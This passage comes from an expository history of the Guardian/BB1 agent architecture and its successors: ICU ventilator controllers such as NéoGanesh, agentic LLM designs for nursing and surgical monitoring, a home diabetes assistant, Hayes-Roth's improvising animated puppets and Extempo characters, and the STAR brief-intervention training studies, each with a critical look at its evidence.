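CORE was the main exception to Uckun's gloomy assessment. It was in routine use, and in some tests physicians followed up to 92 percent of its recommendations. Its developers reported that 40 percent of patients with the most severe form of acute respiratory distress syndrome survived, compared with about 10 percent without computer help. Uckun pointed out that the lower figure came from several centers with widely differing methods of care, so the computer was not the only difference. He attributed much of CORE's acceptance to the hospital's long experience with an integrated information system. The program had access to the patient's data, which the radiologist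 in the Guardian group's own example lacked.

Most of the programs in the survey left treatment to the staff. Ten gave advice or made plans, and only three, including Guardian, were concerned with closed-loop control, in which the program itself changes the treatment. Guardian had done this only in simulation, never on people or animals, and its developers expected it only to advise the staff in a hospital.

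When Guardian raised a simulated patient's fluids, the treatment began as soon as the program chose it. On a ward, a nurse would first have to notice the advice, decide whether to trust it and find time to carry it out. Reasoning two minutes faster helps little if the nurse is busy with another patient for ten. But advice is safer in that a person can catch a bad recommendation before it does harm. Uckun mentioned legal liability and social and cultural factors among the reasons so few closed-loop systems had reached patients.

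### A narrower system at the bedside

One of the few that did was GANESH, which controlled ventilators at the Henri Mondor Hospital in Créteil, France. Dojat, Pachet and colleagues (1997) described its successor in *NéoGanesh*. They placed Guardian among the general architectures, which explored new techniques without any plan for early use. Their own system handled one mode of ventilation, pressure support, in which the patient starts each breath and the machine helps. It monitored the breathing rate, the volume of each breath and the carbon dioxide in exhaled air.

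NéoGanesh took a reading every ten seconds. Every two or five minutes, depending on its last action, it diagnosed the patient's breathing and could change the level of support. One round of reasoning took about a second on an ordinary PC of the time. If the patient stopped breathing, the program immediately switched the ventilator to a mode that did the breathing for them. It ignored a brief disturbance between two similar stable periods, so that a short spell of irregular breathing would not disrupt the plan for weaning. When the patient needed only a low level of support, it could recommend taking them off the ventilator.

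The first clinical test involved 19 patients. NéoGanesh kept the ten good candidates for weaning out of critical zones, such as very slow or very shallow breathing, 99 percent of the time, and the nine sicker patients 90 percent of the time. Dojat and colleagues then ventilated five patients for 24 hours with and without the program, in random order. In a separate study of 38 patients, they compared the program with the usual tests for judging who was ready to breathe alone.

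| | NéoGanesh | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the comfortable zone (5 patients) | 91% | 71% |
| Time in severe situations (5 patients) | 4% | 18% |
| Average pressure support (5 patients) | 18 cmH₂O | 17 cmH₂O |
| Correct when judging a patient ready to breathe alone (38 patients) | 89% | 77% |

The average level of support was about the same with and without the program, so extra support does not explain why the patients were more comfortable. NéoGanesh seems to have timed the support better. But the study had only five patients, and the researchers judged the program by the same comfortable zone it was designed to maintain. A device that adjusts a ventilator every few minutes also has an obvious advantage over staff with other patients to see. A simple controller might have had the same advantage, but the tests did not include one. Hamilton, whose ventilator the study used, paid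 for part of the work.

Despite these limits, the NéoGanesh tests measured what happened to real patients when the program was in charge, which Guardian's tests did not. Dojat and colleagues said they could do this because the task was narrow, and wrote that the system's limitations were "also its strength". NéoGanesh did not account for heart failure, oxygenation problems or neurological problems, any of which can affect weaning.

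Dojat and colleagues built NéoGanesh as a team of software agents, whereas the Guardian group chose a single "individual". One agent processed the data, another classified the patient's state, another followed changes over time and another planned the next action. They passed messages to one another, using a shorter route in emergencies. This design worked on patients, so a program does not need Guardian's central reasoning system to manage a ventilator. But the task was too small to show whether a team could also handle several interacting problems at once, and the need to handle such problems was the Guardian group's main reason for wanting central control.

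### Present-day systems

Large language models have made it much easier to build programs that take in varied medical information and decide on a series of steps. In the neighboring field of nursing, there is still little evidence that such programs benefit patients. The scoping review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found four reports of systems used in clinical work with patients, and none of the outcomes it recorded from them measured illness or death. It found no study that compared ways of assigning responsibility for such systems or evaluated how an organization responded when one caused harm.

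The degree of human control varied widely. In one outpatient reception system, a nurse stepped in when the program was uncertain. In another system, which called patients before procedures, a nurse had to approve every call. In several other studies, nurses and other experts rated the program's output only afterwards, so these studies show little about whether they would have caught a mistake in time to stop it.

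*An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring*, a 2026 design, comes closer to Guardian's task. It proposes a group of language-model agents to follow heart and lung patients before, during and after surgery. Routine actions would go ahead without a person when the agents' confidence was high enough. In one scenario, a stable patient spends eight hours in intensive care while the system approves the usual blood tests and chest X-rays by itself. In another, the patient's risk score rises from 0.42 to 0.71 and several agents coordinate their response.

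Unlike Guardian's demonstrations, which ran on a computer, these scenarios are written descriptions of how the agents should behave, based on the design and on estimates of how long each step would take. In the first, the monitoring agent makes 48 observations five minutes apart, which would cover only four of the eight hours. The designers plan to measure the system's performance with realistic numbers of patients in a pilot study.

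## From patient monitoring to interactive characters

In her 1993 report, Hayes-Roth listed several settings that she thought called for an agent like Guardian. They included hospital and factory monitoring, as well as two jobs for mobile robots in an office, surveillance and working as a factotum, which means doing whatever odd jobs come up. Like Guardian, an office robot has more to attend to than it can handle, but it also moves around. If it goes down one corridor, it can't see what is happening in another, so its actions affect what it can notice next.

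By the mid-1990s, Hayes-Roth's group was also using Guardian's architecture for animated characters. Like Guardian, the characters chose among possible behaviors under control plans that could change at any moment. But while Hayes-Roth had wanted Guardian to be effective, timely and robust, the characters had to be believable and keep people interested.

### A health assistant for the home

Another medical project of the period was designed for use outside the hospital. *An Intelligent Assistant for Patient Health Care* (Miksch, Cheng and Hayes-Roth, 1997) describes the Patient Advocate, a program to help people look after their health between clinic visits. It first addressed gestational diabetes, in which a woman who has never had diabetes develops high blood glucose during pregnancy. The condition affected about 100,000 women a year in the United States at the time and can endanger both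 mother and baby. The woman does most of the monitoring herself at home, with no nurse to ask.

The designers reasoned in the same order as Hayes-Roth's 1993 report. They started with the setting, worked out what behavior it required and then looked for an architecture that could support that behavior. To learn about the setting, they interviewed obstetricians, midwives, nurse practitioners and women who had been pregnant, and took part in meetings with the staff of a diabetes program at Stanford's medical center.

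The Patient Advocate checks the woman's readings for errors, turns the numbers into descriptions such as "slightly high" and compares the results with a clinical guideline. The team wrote the guideline in Asbru, a language for treatment plans that run over weeks or months. An Asbru plan includes its purpose as well as its actions. The purpose of the diabetes plan is to keep blood glucose at or below 100 mg/dl when the woman is fasting and at or below 130 an hour after a meal. The program suspends the plan if glucose stays high for four days and abandons it if she turns out to need insulin.

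Health professionals supply these plans, which concern the patient's treatment, whereas Guardian's control plans directed the program's own reasoning. The Patient Advocate also faced much less time pressure than Guardian. A program that looks back over ten days of readings usually has time to apply all its rules, so the Patient Advocate did little to test Hayes-Roth's ideas about reasoning when time is scarce.

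Getting patients to use the advice was the harder problem. In one example, a woman's glucose is too high after dinner for the second time in a week. The program uses her records of meals and exercise to suggest that she eat less carbohydrate at dinner or exercise more afterwards, and she decides which. Miksch and colleagues thought people rarely need a finished solution and would rather have the problem simplified enough to decide for themselves. They also noted that some patients want plain facts, others prefer to read about people with similar conditions, and some need constant reminding.

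The group had built a prototype of the monitoring and advice component but not the planned links to nurses, appointments and medical libraries. They wanted the diabetes staff to check whether its advice was sound, then to ask pregnant women whether it was useful, and finally to open it to the public on the internet. The 1997 paper presents the design and a sample session but no results from patients.

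### Puppets that improvise

Holding the user's interest was already the main purpose of Stanford's Virtual Theater project, in which Hayes-Roth and her colleagues built animated characters for making up stories. In their method, which Hayes-Roth called directed improvisation, a person gives a character loose directions and the character works out the details during the performance.

Hayes-Roth, Sincoff and colleagues (1995), in *Directed Improvisation with Animated Puppets*, described a version for children. They adapted its creatures, called woggles, from an animation system by Joe Bates at Carnegie Mellon University. In Bates's work, a user entered the woggles' world as another woggle. The Stanford group gave the woggles new movements and the ability to speak and follow directions. Aaron and Nora Hayes-Roth, then aged 13 and 10, made up and recorded the woggles' lines.

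BB1, the system underneath Guardian, also ran the puppets. Each puppet keeps track of what it could do in its current situation. For example, going to a place is an option only if the puppet can see it, and playing together is an option only when another character is there. Like Guardian, the puppet uses a control plan to choose among its options. Its plan combines the child's directions with the puppet's own plans.

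Suppose a child directs a puppet to go to a pedestal. The puppet can bound, jiggle, wobble, hop or make a beeline for it. The designers labeled each gait with properties such as fast, medium or slow. If the puppet's mood calls for slow movement, it picks a slow gait, and if several gaits are slow, it can use any of them. The child sees the puppet do as she asked but doesn't know beforehand how it will get there.

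Children could choose how much the puppet improvised. One kind of menu listed specific actions, such as hopping to the pedestal, and the puppet immediately performed the one the child picked, so the child was in effect an actor playing the character. The other kind listed only general types of behavior, along with moods the child could change. With this menu, the child was more of a director, and the puppet had to improvise.

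Choosing a puppet's behavior is easier than monitoring intensive care because many choices are acceptable and a poor one harms no one. A tie between two operations could delay Guardian when a patient needed urgent attention, but for a puppet it is a source of variety. This tolerance also makes the puppets a weak test of the architecture. A program with no plan for its own behavior could filter a list of gaits by mood and choose one at random, and a child might see little difference. Explicit plans would be more useful in a long story, where a character has to pursue a goal despite interruptions and adjust to what the other characters do.

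### Plot, role and status

In *Directing Improvisational Actors*, a talk the following year, Hayes-Roth (1996) distinguished three kinds of direction: plot, role and characterization. Roughly, the plot determines what happens, the role is a character's part in it, and the characterization is the sort of person who plays that part. She described the three as largely independent, so an author can change one and keep the others.

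"Acting in Character", which she wrote with Robert van Gent and Daniel Huber, applies this idea to social status in master-and-servant scenes. The characters show their status through posture, movement and use of space, as actors do in improvisational theater. A servant might keep his head down, step out of the master's way and stay near the wall. If the same servant stands straight, strolls across the room and sits in the master's chair, the audience will conclude that he is gaining power over the master, even if the dialogue has not changed.

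A direction to play low status can work much like the word "quickly" in Guardian's control plans. It favors some of the available actions without specifying which one to take, but someone still has to decide which postures count as low status.

Walker, Cahn and Whittaker applied Hayes-Roth's criteria for improvisation to speech. They gave characters an abstract description of what to say, such as a request, and let them improvise the wording. They treated a character's way of speaking as a key part of its personality and argued that their method met her criteria.

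Demonstrations of the puppets showed that characters could follow directions and still vary their behavior. Hayes-Roth and colleagues also expected the puppets to help teach children problem-solving, programming concepts, creative writing and social skills, but in 1995 this was a hypothesis they planned to test. Evidence that children enjoyed directing the puppets would not have shown that they learned these skills.

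### Extempo and lifelike characters

Hayes-Roth founded Extempo Systems in 1996 to make interactive characters for the internet, and in February 2000 she received a US patent on directed improvisation by computer characters. She made the case for the business in a Stanford talk, *Characters Everywhere* (Hayes-Roth, 2001). She argued that shops and schools have people who answer questions, remember their visitors and make them feel welcome, while the online world was "a cold and lonely place" where everyone had to serve themselves. She proposed to staff the internet with characters who would work as guides, sales assistants and teachers.

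The comparison leaves out the advantages of self-service. Someone who knows what they want may find it faster with a search box than by talking to a human or virtual shop assistant. Characters are more promising where conversation is part of the task, such as teaching or interview practice.

Her characters included a bartender named Erin, a newscaster named Katherine, and a dog named Jack who hosted a website. By 2004 Hayes-Roth had worked on dozens of characters, and she suggested that they seem more lifelike when they appear conversational, intelligent, individual, social, empathic, variable and coherent. She supported the list with examples from her characters and intuitive comparisons with human behavior.

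Two of these qualities, variability and coherence, can conflict. A bartender who tells the same joke every night needs more variety, but making him cheerful and rude by turns, for no apparent reason, would make him incoherent. Directed improvisation can provide both qualities, since the directions can fix a character's personality and purpose while the details change from one performance to the next.

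Hayes-Roth also proposed a variation on the Turing test to measure how lifelike a character seems. In the original test, a judge converses with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Both the list and her test concern how a character seems to its users. A character can seem empathic by making a kind remark at the right moment, even if it understands nothing about the user's troubles. Her claim does not require characters to have this understanding, so objecting that they lack it does not refute her. But a school or hospital that uses a character needs to know whether talking to it helps people, and a test of how lifelike it seems does not measure that.

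### A virtual coach for clinicians

Hayes-Roth and her colleagues did test for benefit in one application, a program to train clinicians in brief intervention. This is a short, structured conversation meant to help a patient reduce harmful drinking. Learning to do it well takes coaching and practice, usually through live workshops and actors trained to play patients (standardized patients), both of which are expensive. NIH gave Extempo $99,992 for a project from June to November 2003 to find out whether characters could provide the coaching and practice instead (NIH, 2003).

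The proposed coach would direct each student to texts, graphics and videos explaining the skills. The student would then practice on virtual patients, get the coach's comments and move on to what they most needed to learn. The finished program, STAR Workshop, had a coach named Harmony and role-play partners named Nina and Ed.

Hayes-Roth and three colleagues published a first study of STAR in 2004. *Virtual and Augmented Reality in Undergraduate Medical Education in Psychiatry*, a systematic review by Rodda, Mansi and colleagues (2025), reports its results. Students trained with STAR gave 89 percent correct responses, twice their level before training, compared with 61 percent for students who used an electronic book and 50 percent for a control group. Fewer than 50 people took part, and the reviewers did not count the study among the randomized controlled trials they found.

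A later study added a more realistic measure, a telephone interview with a standardized patient. *Automating Individualized Coaching and Authentic Role-play Practice for Brief Intervention Training* (Hayes-Roth, Saker and Amano, 2010) compared three groups of medical and nursing students. One group used STAR, another studied a web-based e-book at their own pace and the third received no training. All of them took short written tests on the steps of the conversation before training, after it and two weeks later, when they also did the telephone interview.

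The STAR students improved significantly more than both other groups on the written tests and scored significantly higher on the telephone interview. The abstract does not give the number of students or the size of the differences, so readers cannot tell from it whether the advantage was large enough to matter in practice.

The telephone interview is the most persuasive part of the study. Students had to use the skill with a live person two weeks after training, so good scores could not come merely from having learned to handle STAR's own characters. But STAR differed from the e-book in offering individual coaching, practice and feedback as well as characters with names and personalities. A version with the same exercises and comments in plain text might have worked equally well. The study is therefore good evidence for the training package, but it doesn't show that lifelike characters made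 the difference. The researchers also concluded that STAR appeared to be cost-effective, though the abstract gives results only for skill.

Rodda and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of simulation in psychiatric teaching and found none that measured how students later behaved with real patients or whether those patients benefited. For brief alcohol counseling, the relevant measures would be whether trained clinicians later raised drinking with their patients and whether the patients drank less.

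Their review also includes an example of the gap between liking a simulation and learning from it. In a randomized trial of suicide risk assessment training with 67 students, 17 of the 18 who gave their opinion rated the virtual patient's simulation of real life as excellent, but most of them preferred videos for learning. The trial found no significant difference in clinical skill between students who trained with the virtual patient and those who did not. In another trial, students scored significantly higher on alcohol screening interviews with standardized patients after three months of practice with a virtual patient. The reviewers judged both trials to be at high risk of bias.

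In the 2004 STAR study, students could type questions in their own words, but the virtual patients had only a limited set of replies. Other programs in the review had the same limit, which makes it hard to practice following up on unexpected answers. Rodda and colleagues suggested that better language processing could allow more natural conversations.
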